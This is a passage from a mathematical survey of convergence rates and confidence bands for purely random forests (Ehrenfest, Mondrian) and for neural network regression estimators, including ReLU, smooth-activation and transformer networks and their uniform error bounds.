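The expectation in k is taken over a tree's random draws. For uniform inputs, Ψ(x) is ρ2^K. Since the algorithm that draws the cells is known, we can calculate Ψ(x) by simulating cells, and only σ² and the distribution of the inputs have to be estimated from the data. Wager and Athey's forests have no such formula.

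The conditions on the subsample size are also milder than theirs. The subsample must leave out a fixed share of the data and be large enough to put a growing number of observations in every cell. The number in a cell is then close to its expected value, and each tree's prediction is nearly a plain sum of independent terms, so s/n need not go to zero. Undersmoothing requires slightly more cells than the most accurate forest would have. Up to logarithms, the standard error of the balanced forest can then shrink like n^(−1/12) for ten inputs and β = 1, a 68% reduction by a million observations, compared with 9% under Wager and Athey's theorem.

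### A confidence band for the whole function

The main theorem of Neumeyer and colleagues gives a band of the form

m̂(x) ± c σ̂ √(Ψ(x)/n) for all x.

The multiplier c replaces 1.96. It is the 95% point of the largest absolute value of a Gaussian process. The correlation of this process between two inputs depends on how much their cells overlap. Simulating the process gives c for the forest's actual depth, so the band does not rely on a limiting distribution for the maximum. The coverage is at least 95% in the limit, uniformly over all functions in a class with bounded roughness, for any β ≤ 1. The theorem assumes that the noise is independent of the inputs, so the noise variance cannot change with x.

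For a finite forest, the proof requires a very large number of trees. With balanced splits, the number of trees must grow faster than 2^K n (log n)², which is about 3.7 million for 32 cells and 2,000 observations. Neumeyer and colleagues used 50 or 100 trees in their simulations and concluded that far fewer trees than the condition requires are enough in practice.

In their first simulations, the true function of the two inputs was (sin(2πx₁) + x₂)/10, the noise was normal, and the subsamples contained three quarters of the data. With 2,000 observations, 32 cells, 100 trees and noise of standard deviation 1, the nominal 95% band covered the whole function in 87% of runs for both kinds of forest. Coverage fell to 82% with heavier-tailed noise from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom.

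These results are weaker evidence than they look because the bands are so wide. The standard version's band extends 0.32 to either side of the estimate, about 3.5 standard errors, but the function varies by only 0.3 over the whole square, so a horizontal plane would fit inside the band. When the sample grew to 8,000 and the number of cells stayed at 32, the band narrowed to ±0.16 and coverage fell to 64%. With 64 cells, the band was ±0.24 and coverage was 86%.

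Bias lowers coverage much more when there are more inputs. With four inputs, 2,000 observations, 32 cells and 50 trees, coverage was 32% for the standard version and 35% for the balanced one. Both were below 1% when the noise's standard deviation was 0.5. Five rounds of splits give each input only 1.25 splits on average. When Neumeyer and colleagues repeated this with m = 0, where there is no bias, coverage returned to its level with two inputs.

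Balancing made little difference in any of these comparisons, probably because each container started with 12 particles, so a few moves hardly changed the odds. With two inputs, the probability that all five of a cell's splits fall on the same input was 2.4%, compared with 6.3% without balancing. The theorem's guarantee did not constrain these trees either, because it allows an input up to 31 splits more than its even share. Both forests did better than a histogram, whose bands were slightly wider and had lower coverage at almost every sample size.

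### Mondrian forests

A Mondrian forest avoids thin cells by splitting long sides more often. The Mondrian process that draws its trees runs in time, from 0 until a chosen lifetime λ (unrelated to the λ in the sufficient impurity decrease condition):

1. Start at time 0 with the unit cube.
2. For each cell, draw a random waiting time from an exponential distribution whose rate is the sum of the cell's side lengths.
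3. If the waiting time ends before λ, split the cell. Choose the input with probability proportional to the side length, and the threshold uniformly along that side.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the two new cells.

The probability that no split has cut a given box by time λ is e^(−λ|C|), where |C| is the sum of the box's side lengths. This formula determines the distribution of the cell containing x. The distances from x to the cell's border in the 2d axis directions are independent, and each is exponential with mean 1/λ unless the border of the cube comes first. If x is far from the cube's border, each side of its cell is therefore about 2/λ long on average. *Minimax optimal rates for Mondrian trees and forests* (Mourtada, Gaïffas and Scornet, 2018) derives this and proves that the expected number of cells is exactly (1 + λ)^d.

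If m has bounded slope, the squared bias is therefore of order 1/λ². The variance is of order λ^d/n, because a typical cell holds about n/λ^d observations. The two are of the same order when λ = n^(1/(d+2)), which gives an average squared error of order n^(−2/(d+2)), the minimax rate. The same argument gives the minimax rate for all β ≤ 1, even with a single tree. This was the first proof that a purely random forest can reach the minimax rate with more than one input.

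Averaging over many trees reduces the bias for smoother functions. Suppose m has a single input and slope b. A tree predicts roughly the value of m at the centre of the cell, so its error is about b times the signed distance from x to the centre. That distance has mean zero and variance 1/(2λ²), since the cell is equally likely to extend further to the left or to the right. The expected squared bias is therefore b²/(2λ²) for one tree and b²/(2Bλ²) for the average of B trees. The curvature of m adds a bias that averaging cannot remove, but it is only of order 1/λ² before squaring.

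With enough trees, the squared bias is therefore of order 1/λ⁴ instead of 1/λ². Balancing this with λ^d/n gives a squared error of order n^(−4/(d+4)), the minimax rate for β = 2. The number of trees must be at least of order n^(2/(d+4)), which is about 250 for one input and a million observations if the constant is 1. Mourtada and colleagues prove the minimax rate for all β up to 2. They also show that a single tree cannot reach it for β = 2, even when m(x) = 1 + x.

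This improvement holds only away from the border of the cube. Near the border a cell can extend much further in one direction than the other, so the errors no longer cancel and the squared bias is again of order 1/λ². The affected strip has width of order 1/λ and adds about 1/λ³ to the average squared error. Over the whole cube, the proved rate for β = 2 is therefore n^(−3/(d+3)).

The best λ depends on β, which is unknown in practice. Mourtada and colleagues solve this for the average error by fitting forests with λ = 1, 2, 4 and so on to half of the data, and using the other half to combine two of them. The same procedure reaches the minimax rate for every β up to 2.

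### Normality and bias correction for Mondrian forests

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Underwood (2025), in *Inference with Mondrian Random Forests*, proved the limit theorem. At any fixed x inside the cube, the forest's variance is approximately

(λ^d/n) × (σ²(x)/f(x)) × 0.409^d,

where f is the density of the inputs and the noise variance σ²(x) may change with x. The gap between the distribution of the standardised random error and the normal one is at most of order √(λ^d/n) + 1/B if the outcomes have three bounded moments. All trees use the full data, and there is no subsampling.

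The Mondrian process produces very small cells often enough that the average of 1/volume² over random cells is infinite, which rules out the standard central limit arguments for a single tree. Two independent trees are unlikely to both have a very small cell at the same x, so the problem disappears in a large forest. The theorem requires the number of trees, B, to be at least of order (log n)^d. With a million observations, (log n)^d is about 190 for two inputs and 250 billion for ten.

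The theorem centres the distribution on the forest's mean given the inputs and the trees. For β ≥ 2, undersmoothing means that the lifetime λ must grow faster than n^(1/(d+4)). Cattaneo and colleagues offer a correction as an alternative to pure undersmoothing. They fit one forest with lifetime λ and another with lifetime 1.5λ, and compute

1.8 × (forest with 1.5λ) − 0.8 × (forest with λ).

The coefficients sum to 1, so m(x) is unchanged. The part of the bias proportional to 1/λ² cancels, because 1.8/1.5² = 0.8. Combining more forests can remove further bias terms, and with enough forests the estimate reaches the minimax rate at x for every β > 0.

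The correction raises the variance. At the same λ, the formulas of Cattaneo and colleagues give the corrected forest a variance twice as large with one input, nearly four times as large with two and about 170 times as large with ten. Because the corrected forest has less bias, a smaller λ can offset part of this increase.

In simulations, the corrected intervals worked well with few input variables. The simulations used 1,000 observations, 800 trees per forest and noise of standard deviation 0.3. The regression function was the sum of sin(πx_j), estimated at the centre of the cube. λ was chosen from the data to suit the uncorrected forest and then used for both versions.

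| Inputs d | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, corrected | Interval width, uncorrected | Interval width, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 95.3% | 0.093 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 71.1% | 94.9% | 0.189 | 0.335 |

For one input, the uncorrected forest's bias was as large as its standard error, and its coverage was close to the 83% expected in that case. The simulations cover only a single point and a very smooth function. The theory extends to any finite list of inputs, but neither the theorems nor the simulations give a confidence band for all x.

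### Which trees the minimax results cover

The minimax theorems for forests concern algorithms quite different from standard forests. Those for Ehrenfest and Mondrian forests hold for the usual smoothness classes, but the splits ignore the data. Vu and Watson point out that such results do little to explain why standard forests predict well. The same applies to tessellation forests, which cut cells at oblique angles and also reach minimax rates with splits that ignore the data. Another theorem covers the trees that a search over all possible trees would find, but a greedy algorithm generally does not find them. Before their own work, Vu and Watson knew of only one minimax result for a forest with data-driven splits, and that forest used a modified splitting criterion and fitted a regression inside each cell.

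| Forest | How it splits | Minimax rate | Normal around m(x) | Confidence band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard centred | midpoint of a random input | only for one input | yes | yes |
| Ehrenfest centred | midpoint, balanced inputs | β ≤ 1, average and largest error | yes | yes |
| Mondrian | random threshold, long sides first | β ≤ 2, or any β > 0 at a fixed x after correction | yes | finite lists of inputs only |
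| Vu and Watson's | greedy CART splits | average error, special class of functions | not proved | not proved |

### What these forests give up

A forest that ignores the data cannot favor the inputs that matter when it splits. Suppose m depends only on x₁. To get cells that are 0.1 wide on average in x₁, a Mondrian forest needs λ = 20. With one input, this gives 21 cells with about 48,000 of a million observations each. With nine irrelevant inputs added, the same λ gives 21^10 cells, or about 17 trillion, and almost all of them are empty. The forest has to use much wider cells, and its convergence rate for functions with bounded slope slows from n^(−1/3) to n^(−1/12). At a million observations, these factors are 0.01 and 0.32. A CART forest can make most of its splits on x₁. The Mondrian forest's cells also have the same typical size everywhere, so they are no finer where m is steep.

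Mayala and colleagues find that centred forests with about one observation per cell have larger bias and converge more slowly than an average of nearest-neighbour predictions over subsamples, though neither method learns which inputs matter. They suggest that forests predict well in practice because their splits adapt to the data.

*Analysis of a Random Forests Model* (2010) shows that if centred forests split almost only on the S inputs that matter, their convergence rate depends on S and not on the total number of inputs, d. Klusowski's sharper version of this rate beats the minimax rate for functions of all d inputs when S is at most about 0.72d. The algorithm must first learn which inputs matter, and the proposed method is to compare candidate splits on a second, independent sample. For Mondrian forests, Cattaneo and colleagues suggest, as future work, giving each input its own lifetime,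 so that an irrelevant input with a lifetime near zero would hardly ever be split.

A practitioner can already copy part of this by hand by using some of the data to pick a few inputs and fitting a Mondrian or centred forest to those inputs on the rest. The theorems apply to the second step because the choice of inputs does not depend on the outcomes that the forest averages. The interval is for the average outcome given the chosen inputs, which equals m(x) only if the discarded inputs are irrelevant.

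## How close do neural networks come to the best possible average error?

Purely random forests can reach the minimax rate, but that rate is slow with ten inputs, and these forests, unlike neural networks, cannot exploit a simpler structure in m. If m combines functions of a few inputs each, the average (L2) error of the best-fitting network shrinks almost as fast as that of any estimator, even if the researcher does not know which inputs each function uses.

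### The least-squares network

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function, the activation. ReLU networks use σ(z) = max(0, z). With L hidden layers, the network is the function

f(x) = A_L σ(A_{L−1} σ(… σ(A_0 x + v_1) …) + v_L),

where the A's are matrices of weights, the v's are vectors of constants and σ acts on each entry separately. The architecture fixes the depth L, the width of each layer (its number of units) and sometimes the number of weights that may differ from zero. The least-squares network minimises

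(1/n) Σ (Y_i − f(X_i))²

over all weights that the architecture allows. The definition leaves open how to find this network.

Every ReLU network is piecewise linear. Piecewise linear methods usually cannot benefit from more than two derivatives of m, but depth removes this limit. Take the function x² on [0, 1], and let T(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − 1/2), which rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0. Applying T repeatedly to its own output doubles the number of teeth each time, and

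x² ≈ x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − …,

with an error of at most 4^(−(k+1)) after k terms. Ten layers with a few units each therefore give x² to within about 0.0000002. A network with one hidden layer needs about 700 units for the same accuracy. Networks can then multiply, since xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, and so approximate any polynomial. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, divides the input space into small cubes and builds a network that approximates the Taylor polynomial of a smooth function on each cube.

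### Approximation, complexity and optimisation

The results on average error rest on one decomposition. Up to a constant factor and a term of order 1/n, the expected squared average error is at most

approximation error + (log J)/n + Δ.

The approximation error is the average squared distance between m and the closest network in the class. J, which measures the complexity of the class, is the smallest number of functions such that every network in the class lies within 1/n of one of them at every input. Δ is the optimisation gap, the expected difference between the fitted network's training loss and the lowest training loss in the class. For the least-squares network, Δ = 0.

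The complexity term comes from the risk of fitting noise. Suppose the class contains only J functions, one of which is m, and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. The least-squares estimate m̂ fits the sample at least as well as m does, which rearranges to

(1/n) Σ (m̂(X_i) − m(X_i))² ≤ (2/n) Σ ε_i (m̂(X_i) − m(X_i)).

Let D² be the left side. If m̂ were a fixed function, the right side would be normal with standard deviation 2σD/√n. Since m̂ is one of J functions, the right side is at most about √(2 log J) times that standard deviation, which is the typical maximum of J such normal variables. Dividing by D and squaring shows that D² is at most about 8σ²(log J)/n.

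For ReLU networks with W nonzero weights, log J is at most of order W L log n. Larger networks approximate m better but have higher complexity. If m has d inputs and smoothness β, the approximation error is of order W^(−2β/d), up to logarithms. The approximation error equals W/n when W = n^(d/(2β+d)), and both are then of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)), which is Stone's minimax rate for the squared average error.

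### Functions built from simpler functions

Schmidt-Hieber's main theorem assumes that m is a composition,

m = g_k ∘ … ∘ g_1 ∘ g_0.

Each g_i turns one list of numbers into another. Every number that it returns depends on at most t_i of the numbers it receives, through a function with smoothness β_i. The effective smoothness of stage i is

β_i* = β_i × min(β_{i+1}, 1) × … × min(β_k, 1).

The extra factors appear because an error in an early stage passes through all later ones. If the next stage takes a square root, which has smoothness 1/2, an error of 0.0001 near zero becomes 0.01. If the later stages have bounded slopes, they enlarge the error by at most a constant factor, so their smoothness does not matter for this error.

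Let R be the slowest of the stages' rates,

R = max over i of n^(−2β_i*/(2β_i* + t_i)).

The number of inputs d does not appear in the exponent. The theorem states that the expected squared average error is at most of order R log³ n, under these conditions:

- The noise is standard normal and independent of the inputs.
- No weight exceeds 1 in absolute value.
- The depth L is a sufficiently large multiple of log n.
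- Every hidden layer has at least of order nR units.
- The number of nonzero weights is of order nR log n.
- The optimisation gap Δ is at most of order R log³ n.

For example, suppose m has ten inputs and is a sum of five functions of two inputs each, all with smoothness 2:

m(x) = h₁(x₁, x₂) + h₂(x₃, x₄) + … + h₅(x₉, x₁₀).

The first stage computes the five values, so t₀ = 2 and β₀ = 2. The second stage adds them, so t₁ = 5. Addition has derivatives of every order, so we can set β₁ = 5. The first stage then has rate n^(−4/6) = n^(−2/3), and the second is no slower. If we knew only that m is a function of ten inputs with smoothness 2, the rate would be n^(−4/14) = n^(−2/7). At a million observations, these rates are about 0.0001 and 0.019, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the root average error takes 8 times as much data in the first case and 128 times as much in the second.

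With all constants set to 1, the theorem requires layers of at least 100 units and about 1,400 nonzero weights in this example. The original condition on depth required about 146 layers. Schmidt-Hieber and Vu's *Correction to "Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function"* replaced it with one that requires about 97. A network with 97 layers of 100 units has almost a million possible weights, so nearly all of them must be zero.

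Schmidt-Hieber also proves that no estimator can improve on the order of R over the whole class if the density of the inputs is bounded away from zero and infinity and no function takes more inputs than the earlier stages supply. The proof uses Stone's idea of hiding small bumps, here in the stage with the slowest rate. But the upper bound has an extra factor of log³ n, which is about 2,600 at a million observations and raises 0.0001 to 0.26. Schmidt-Hieber thinks this factor is probably an artefact of the proof.

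Some classical methods provably cannot take advantage of such structure. When m(x) = h(x₁ + … + x_d) and h has bounded slope, the least-squares network converges at the rate n^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors, for any d. Schmidt-Hieber shows that wavelet series, which estimate m as a weighted sum of fixed local waves, cannot converge faster than n^(−2/(2+d)), which is n^(−1/6) for ten inputs.

### Weaker conditions on the network and the noise

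Bauer and Kohler (2019), in *On deep learning as a remedy for the curse of dimensionality*, prove a similar result for networks with smooth activation functions. The regression functions they consider take at most d* weighted sums of the inputs at each step, and the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d*)) depends on d* instead of d. The activation must be at least as smooth as m, which excludes ReLU. Like Schmidt-Hieber, they restrict the number of nonzero weights. This is hard to implement because Schmidt-Hieber's theorem gives the number of nonzero weights but not their positions.

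Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, removed the restriction. Their networks are fully connected, so every weight between neighbouring layers may be nonzero. In the example with ten inputs, and with constants set to 1, the network needs 14 layers of 10 units. The width can instead stay fixed while the depth grows to about 140 layers. The proof uses each of the 100 weights between two layers of 10 units to store one derivative of the target function. The theorem also allows the noise to depend on the inputs, as long as the outcomes have light tails. If the right width and depth are unknown, the researcher can fit several networks on half of the data and choose the one that performs best on the other half.

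These networks are small only if we ignore the constants. The explicit formula in Kohler and Langer's construction gives a width of about 61,000 for a single function of two inputs, instead of 10. The error bound also contains log⁶ n, which is about 7 million at a million observations. Kohler and Langer did not try to keep the constants small, so the theorem is evidence about the rate, not about accuracy at realistic sample sizes. *Analysis of the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network* (Langer, 2018) proves the same rate for the sigmoid activation 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with a fixed number of layers.

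Structure other than composition can also help. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions*, show that fully connected ReLU networks also reach the minimax rate, up to logarithms, when m is smoother in some inputs than in others. The sum of 1/β_j over all inputs, where β_j is the smoothness in input j, then replaces d/β in the rate. If m has bounded slope in one input and smoothness 20 in nine others, this sum is 1.45 and the rate is about n^(−0.58), compared with n^(−1/6) if m had only bounded slope in all ten.

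All of these theorems require light-tailed noise. *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2022) assumes only that the noise has p finite moments, for some p ≥ 2. Some noise terms in a sample can then be as large as n^(1/p), which is 1,000 for p = 2 and a million observations. ReLU networks can fit such outliers with narrow peaks, which lowers the training loss but raises the error. Fan and colleagues prove that this slows the worst-case rate of the least-squares network, whereas in linear regression a finite variance is enough for the usual rate.

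Their remedy is the Huber loss, which grows like the squared error up to a threshold and only linearly beyond it. If the noise is asymmetric, this loss introduces a bias, so the threshold must rise with n. For the sum of five functions at a million observations, their rates give these squared average errors, without constants and logarithms:

| Finite moments of the noise | Least squares | Huber loss |
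|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.00025 |
| 10 | 0.00019 | 0.00014 |
| Light tails | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

If the noise is symmetric, the Huber loss attains the rate for light tails without a rising threshold. *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (Chen, 2023) instead addresses contamination of some of the data. Its method replaces least squares with pairwise comparisons between candidate networks and still attains the minimax rate for compositions.

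### Transformers and the size of the weights

A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, takes a sequence of vectors called tokens. Attention layers combine information from different tokens, and feedforward layers then process each token separately. Lai and Sun (2026), in *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression*, prove that the least-squares transformer has a squared average error of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)) log² n with high probability, where d is the number of tokens times the length of each. They assume normal noise and allow any β > 0.

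In this theorem, only the feedforward layers grow with the sample, while the attention layers keep a fixed number of weights. The number of feedforward weights grows in proportion to the layers' width instead of its square, so most possible connections must be absent. The proof therefore shows that transformers can match ordinary ReLU networks, but not that attention improves the rate. Since the theorem assumes only smoothness, it does not avoid the curse of dimensionality. For 100 tokens of ten numbers each and β = 2, halving the square root of the average error takes about 10^151 times as much data.

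Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) remove the logarithmic factor for β ≤ 1 in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation*, using a special activation that joins a triangular wave to an exponential curve. Their networks have at most 19 hidden layers of H units and store every weight in b binary digits. The least-squares network attains the minimax rate whenever H²b is of order n^(d/(2β+d)). With ten inputs, bounded slope (β = 1) and a million observations, n^(d/(2β+d)) is 100,000, so layers of 224 units with 2 binary digits per weight work as well as layers of 23 units with 189, ignoring constants. A similar trade-off holds between the width and the largest permitted weight.

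This choice is not available with ReLU networks, because at a fixed width and depth their worst-case approximation error stays above a positive limit even if the weights can be arbitrarily large. However, Li and colleagues combine earlier results to show that ReLU networks of fixed depth attain the rate (log n/n)^(2β/(2β+d)) for β ≤ 1. In the same example, the logarithm makes the error only about 1.5 times as large, so the special activation matters more for approximation theory than for accuracy.

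### What minimax optimality means here

All of these theorems bound the quantity

sup over m in the class of E ∫ (m̂(x) − m(x))² P(dx).

The supremum makes the guarantee uniform only over a restricted class of functions. If m is a smooth function of all ten inputs without the additive structure, Schmidt-Hieber's theorem gives only the rate n^(−2/7), up to logarithmic factors.

The estimate's training loss must also be close to the global minimum. Schmidt-Hieber proves that if the gap Δ between the two is larger than the order of R log³ n, the squared average error is of the same order as Δ. If the training loss stays 0.01 above its minimum, the error stays of order 0.01, however large the sample. Researchers usually cannot measure this gap because the minimum is unknown. Whether gradient descent makes it small enough is a separate question.

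The assumption also matters when comparing networks with forests. With many irrelevant inputs, the least-squares network learns XOR from far fewer observations than greedy trees need. But a tree chosen by exhaustive search does too, so part of the network's advantage comes from assuming that the search problem is already solved.

Finally, the integral averages over x, so the theorems do not rule out a spike at a given input, and a small ReLU network can produce one. Consider the function

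peak(x) = max(0, 1 − 2 Σ |x_j − 1/2|),

which equals 1 at the centre of the unit cube and has slope 2 in each input. Since |z| = σ(z) + σ(−z), a network needs only 21 ReLU units to compute it. With ten uniform inputs, the peak covers one part in 3.6 million of the cube, and a sample of a million observations misses it entirely with probability 76%. In that case, adding the peak to a least-squares network leaves the training loss unchanged. It changes an average squared error of 0.0001 by at most about 1.3%, but it moves the estimate at the centre by 1. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem covers the network with the peak as well, because it fixes only the order of the number of weights.

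The theorems also do not give the distribution of the error, because their proofs only bound the effect of the noise by its largest value over the whole class of networks. The error of a purely random forest splits into a bias and a sum of independent noise terms, but the error of a least-squares network does not, because all of its weights are fitted jointly to the outcomes.

The usual confidence interval could fail even if the random part of the error were normal, as it does for the histogram with the most accurate bin width. As with that histogram, the network size that gives the best rate makes the bounds on squared bias and variance equal, up to logarithmic factors.

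## Do neural networks converge at every point, and uniformly?

The theorems on average error do not imply that a network converges at any particular input. As the previous section showed, adding a narrow peak to a least-squares network can change its estimate at an input x by 1 without changing its training loss. If the peak narrows fast enough as n grows, the loss stays the same in almost every sample. The networks with and without the peak then fit the data equally well, but at least one is wrong at x by 1/2 or more. The known results on pointwise and uniform convergence rule out such peaks by limiting the slope or higher derivatives of the network, or by changing the training criterion.

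### What a limit on the slope gives

If the slope of the error function m̂ − m stays below a fixed limit, the earlier inequality bounds the largest error by a constant times the root average error raised to the power 2/(d + 2). The root average error shrinks at best like n^(−1/2), so the best bound this argument can give on the largest error is of order n^(−1/(d+2)). With ten inputs and a million observations, that is 0.32, ignoring constants. A cone-shaped error function with the steepest permitted slope attains the inequality up to a constant, so a slope limit and a small average error cannot give a better rate by themselves.

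### Why splines and histograms are easier

A histogram with fixed bins cannot produce a peak narrower than a bin. If it has K bins of equal probability, an error of h in one bin adds h²/K to the average squared error. Its largest error is therefore at most √K times its root-mean-square error. Splines and other series estimators, which fit a weighted sum of K fixed functions, satisfy similar inequalities.

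Their linear form also helps, because the random error at each x is a weighted sum of the noise terms, with weights that do not depend on the outcomes. For a histogram with 100 bins, a million observations and noise of standard deviation 1, each bin has a standard error of 0.01, and the largest of the 100 random errors is typically about 0.03. Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, says that the classical proofs rely on this linear form and therefore do not carry over to deep networks.

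A network that keeps its hidden weights at random starting values and fits only its output weights is again linear in the fitted weights. *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves* (2026) bounds the largest error of such networks. With K hidden units, part of the bias term in the bound is of order √K times the network's approximation error. A sharper bound on one step of the proof would remove the factor of √K.

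### Least-squares ReLU networks

In an ordinary network, the fit also determines where the units bend, so least squares can reduce the error on the sample by building peaks that fit the noise. With normal noise and a million observations, the largest noise term is about 4.9σ. With ten uniform inputs, a peak of the earlier shape centred on that observation contains no other observation with probability at least 76%. Scaled to a height of 4.9σ, the peak has a slope of about 10σ in each input. It lowers the sum of squared errors on the sample by about 24σ² and barely changes the average error. Whether the best-fitting network builds such a peak depends on what else those units could fit. A moderate limit on the slope does not prevent it, because a million observations leave large gaps in ten dimensions.

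Ding and colleagues prove that the largest error of a least-squares ReLU network can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/(d+1)), however smooth m is and even if the noise has light tails. A particular network may do better.

Suppose m has ten inputs and smoothness 10. The table ignores constants and, except in the second row, logarithmic factors.

| Quantity | Rate | At n = 1,000,000 | Data needed to halve it |
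|---|---|---|---|
| Root average error, best possible | n^(−1/3) | 0.01 | 8 times |
| Largest error, best possible | (log n/n)^(1/3) | 0.024 | about 9 times |
| Largest error, ReLU, lower bound | n^(−1/11) | 0.28 | 2,048 times |
| Largest error, ReLU, from the slope argument | n^(−1/18) | 0.46 | 262,144 times |

A ReLU network can have the best possible average error, up to logarithmic factors, while its largest error is more than ten times what another method could achieve. The last row applies the slope argument to a root average error of n^(−1/3). If the average error were n^(−1/2), as for a straight-line fit, the slope argument would give n^(−1/12), which is close to the lower bound.

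### Smooth activation functions

Ding and colleagues attribute the slow rate to the kink in ReLU, so they study smooth activations such as SiLU, which is z/(1 + e^(−z)), and GELU, which multiplies z by the standard normal distribution function. Both are close to ReLU when z is far from zero, but they have derivatives of every order.

Let γ be the smallest ratio of smoothness to number of inputs among the functions that make up m. For light-tailed noise, they prove that the expected largest error of the least-squares network is at most of order

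n^(−0.99γ/(2γ+2)),

up to logarithms, where any number below 1 can replace 0.99. In the example with smoothness 10 and ten inputs, γ is 1, and the error is of order 0.03 at a million observations. The earlier sum of five functions of two inputs, each with smoothness 2, also has γ = 1. The rate for it is the same, although m has ten inputs in all. If the noise has only two finite moments, the rate for γ = 1 slows from about n^(−1/4) to about n^(−1/6).

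Smoothness rules out narrow peaks more strongly than a slope limit does. In the inequality between the two errors, the exponent 2k/(2k + d) rises with the number k of bounded derivatives. With ten inputs, it is 1/2 for k = 5 and 0.99 for k = 495. Ding and colleagues apply the inequality to the difference between the fitted network and the best approximating network, since both have derivatives of every order. They bound the distance between the approximating network and m separately.

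The result requires a constant A such that the k-th derivatives of the networks stay below (Ak)^k on the whole cube for every k. Ding and colleagues prove a bound of this form for a good approximating network, but only on a subset that covers almost all of the cube. If A stays fixed while the approximating networks approach m, then m satisfies the bound too, so it has infinitely many derivatives. If m has only two derivatives, A has to grow with the network, and the constant in the error bound grows with A.

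The constants also mean that the advantage appears only in larger samples. With A = 1 and ten inputs, using 495 derivatives multiplies the bound by about 2 × 10^13. Using two derivatives instead of one improves the bound only when the root average error is below about 0.00024. In the theorem, the effective sample size for a network of depth D and width W is n/(D⁴W⁶). For ReLU networks the corresponding divisor is about D²W², so the proved rate for smooth networks beats the lower bound for ReLU networks only if γ is above about 2/(d − 1), which is 0.22 for ten inputs. For rougher functions, the theory does not show an advantage for smooth activations.

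Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks*, find a separate advantage of smooth activations. Networks that use them can exploit any amount of smoothness in m at a constant depth, whereas a ReLU network's depth limits how much it can exploit.

### Simulations with smooth and ReLU networks

Ding and colleagues simulated a function of eight uniform inputs with heavy-tailed noise, and trained networks of depth 4 and width 4 with the Huber loss. They repeated each setting 100 times. One version was a residual network, which adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output. These are the results for noise from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom and a Huber threshold of 1:

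| Network | Average error, n = 512 | Average error, n = 2,048 | Largest error, n = 512 | Largest error, n = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.69 | 0.29 | 2.09 | 1.51 |
| SiLU | 0.72 | 0.26 | 1.92 | 1.18 |
| SiLU, residual | 0.62 | 0.22 | 2.01 | 1.01 |

The largest error fell by 28% for the ReLU network, by 39% for the SiLU network and by half for the residual network. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the residual design rather than the activation.

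These results support the theory's prediction that errors shrink as the sample grows, but not its rates. Across the three sample sizes, the average errors shrink with fitted exponents of 0.63 to 0.76. That is faster than for a correctly specified straight-line fit, and no method can keep up such a rate as the sample grows. The samples are also far too small for the theorem, because D⁴W⁶ is about a million for these networks. Ding and colleagues measured the largest error at 10,000 random points, which can miss narrow peaks. With eight input variables, a peak of the earlier shape covers 1/40,320 of the cube, so all 10,000 points miss it in about 78% of cases.

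They also fitted both kinds of network to 1.84 million ozone measurements from the United States and predicted the effect of warming. The ReLU network's maps were about 46% rougher than the other network's, but the true effect is unknown, so the smoother maps are not necessarily more accurate.

### Changing the training criterion

Imaizumi keeps the ReLU network and replaces least squares with adversarial training, a method for protecting networks against small, malicious changes to their inputs. For each observation, the ordinary version finds the input within distance h of X_i at which the network's prediction is furthest from Y_i. It then adjusts the network to reduce these worst-case errors.

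Imaizumi proves that this version can be inconsistent. For some choice of m, noise, input distribution and h, the average squared error stays above a positive constant with probability of at least one half, whatever the sample size and architecture. The problem is that Y_i belongs to X_i, but the criterion compares it with predictions at other inputs. Take one input and suppose m has slope b near X_i. Even if the network equals m, its worst-case error there is |ε_i| + |b|h, whose square has the mean

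σ² + 2|b|h E|ε_i| + b²h².

The last two terms act as a penalty on steep slopes. Their weight depends on h and not on n, so more data does not remove the penalty.

The corrected version first computes another estimate of m, which must be continuous and uniformly consistent, and uses its value at each shifted input in place of Y_i. For β ≤ 1 Imaizumi suggests a nearest-neighbour average, and for smoother functions a Bayesian spline estimate. If the first estimate attains the minimax uniform rate, so does the network, up to logarithmic factors. The proof needs no limit on the slope, because if the error at x is δ, every observation within h of x has a worst-case error of at least δ. The average of the squared worst-case errors is then at least δ² times the share of such observations.

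With ten uniform inputs and h = 1/8, that share is about one in a million, so the squared largest error could be a million times the average that training controls. More importantly, the method assumes most of what it proves, because the first estimate must already converge uniformly. Its error enters the bound for the network, so the theorem does not show that the network improves on it. For example, if m is a sum of functions of two inputs each and the first estimate is a nearest-neighbour average, that estimate cannot exploit the structure of m, and the bound stays at the slow rate for functions of all ten inputs.

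In Imaizumi's simulations, with up to 1,600 observations and one, two or seven inputs, the corrected network's largest error fell steadily in almost all cases. The least-squares network's largest error fell more slowly or not at all. Ordinary adversarial training sometimes did as well as the corrected network, depending on m.

### Optimal uniform rates with one input

For a single input and a bounded slope, least squares itself attains the best uniform rate. *Local convergence rates of the nonparametric least squares estimator* (Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov, 2022) proves this using the fact that the estimate minimises the training loss. The slope argument alone gives a weaker result. From a root mean squared error of n^(−1/3), it gives a largest error of order n^(−2/9), or 0.046 at a million observations, compared with the minimax 0.024.

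They study the least-squares fit among all functions with slope at most 1. The noise is normal, and m must have a slope strictly below 1. With high probability, the error at every x is then at most a constant times

(log n / (n p(x)))^(1/3),

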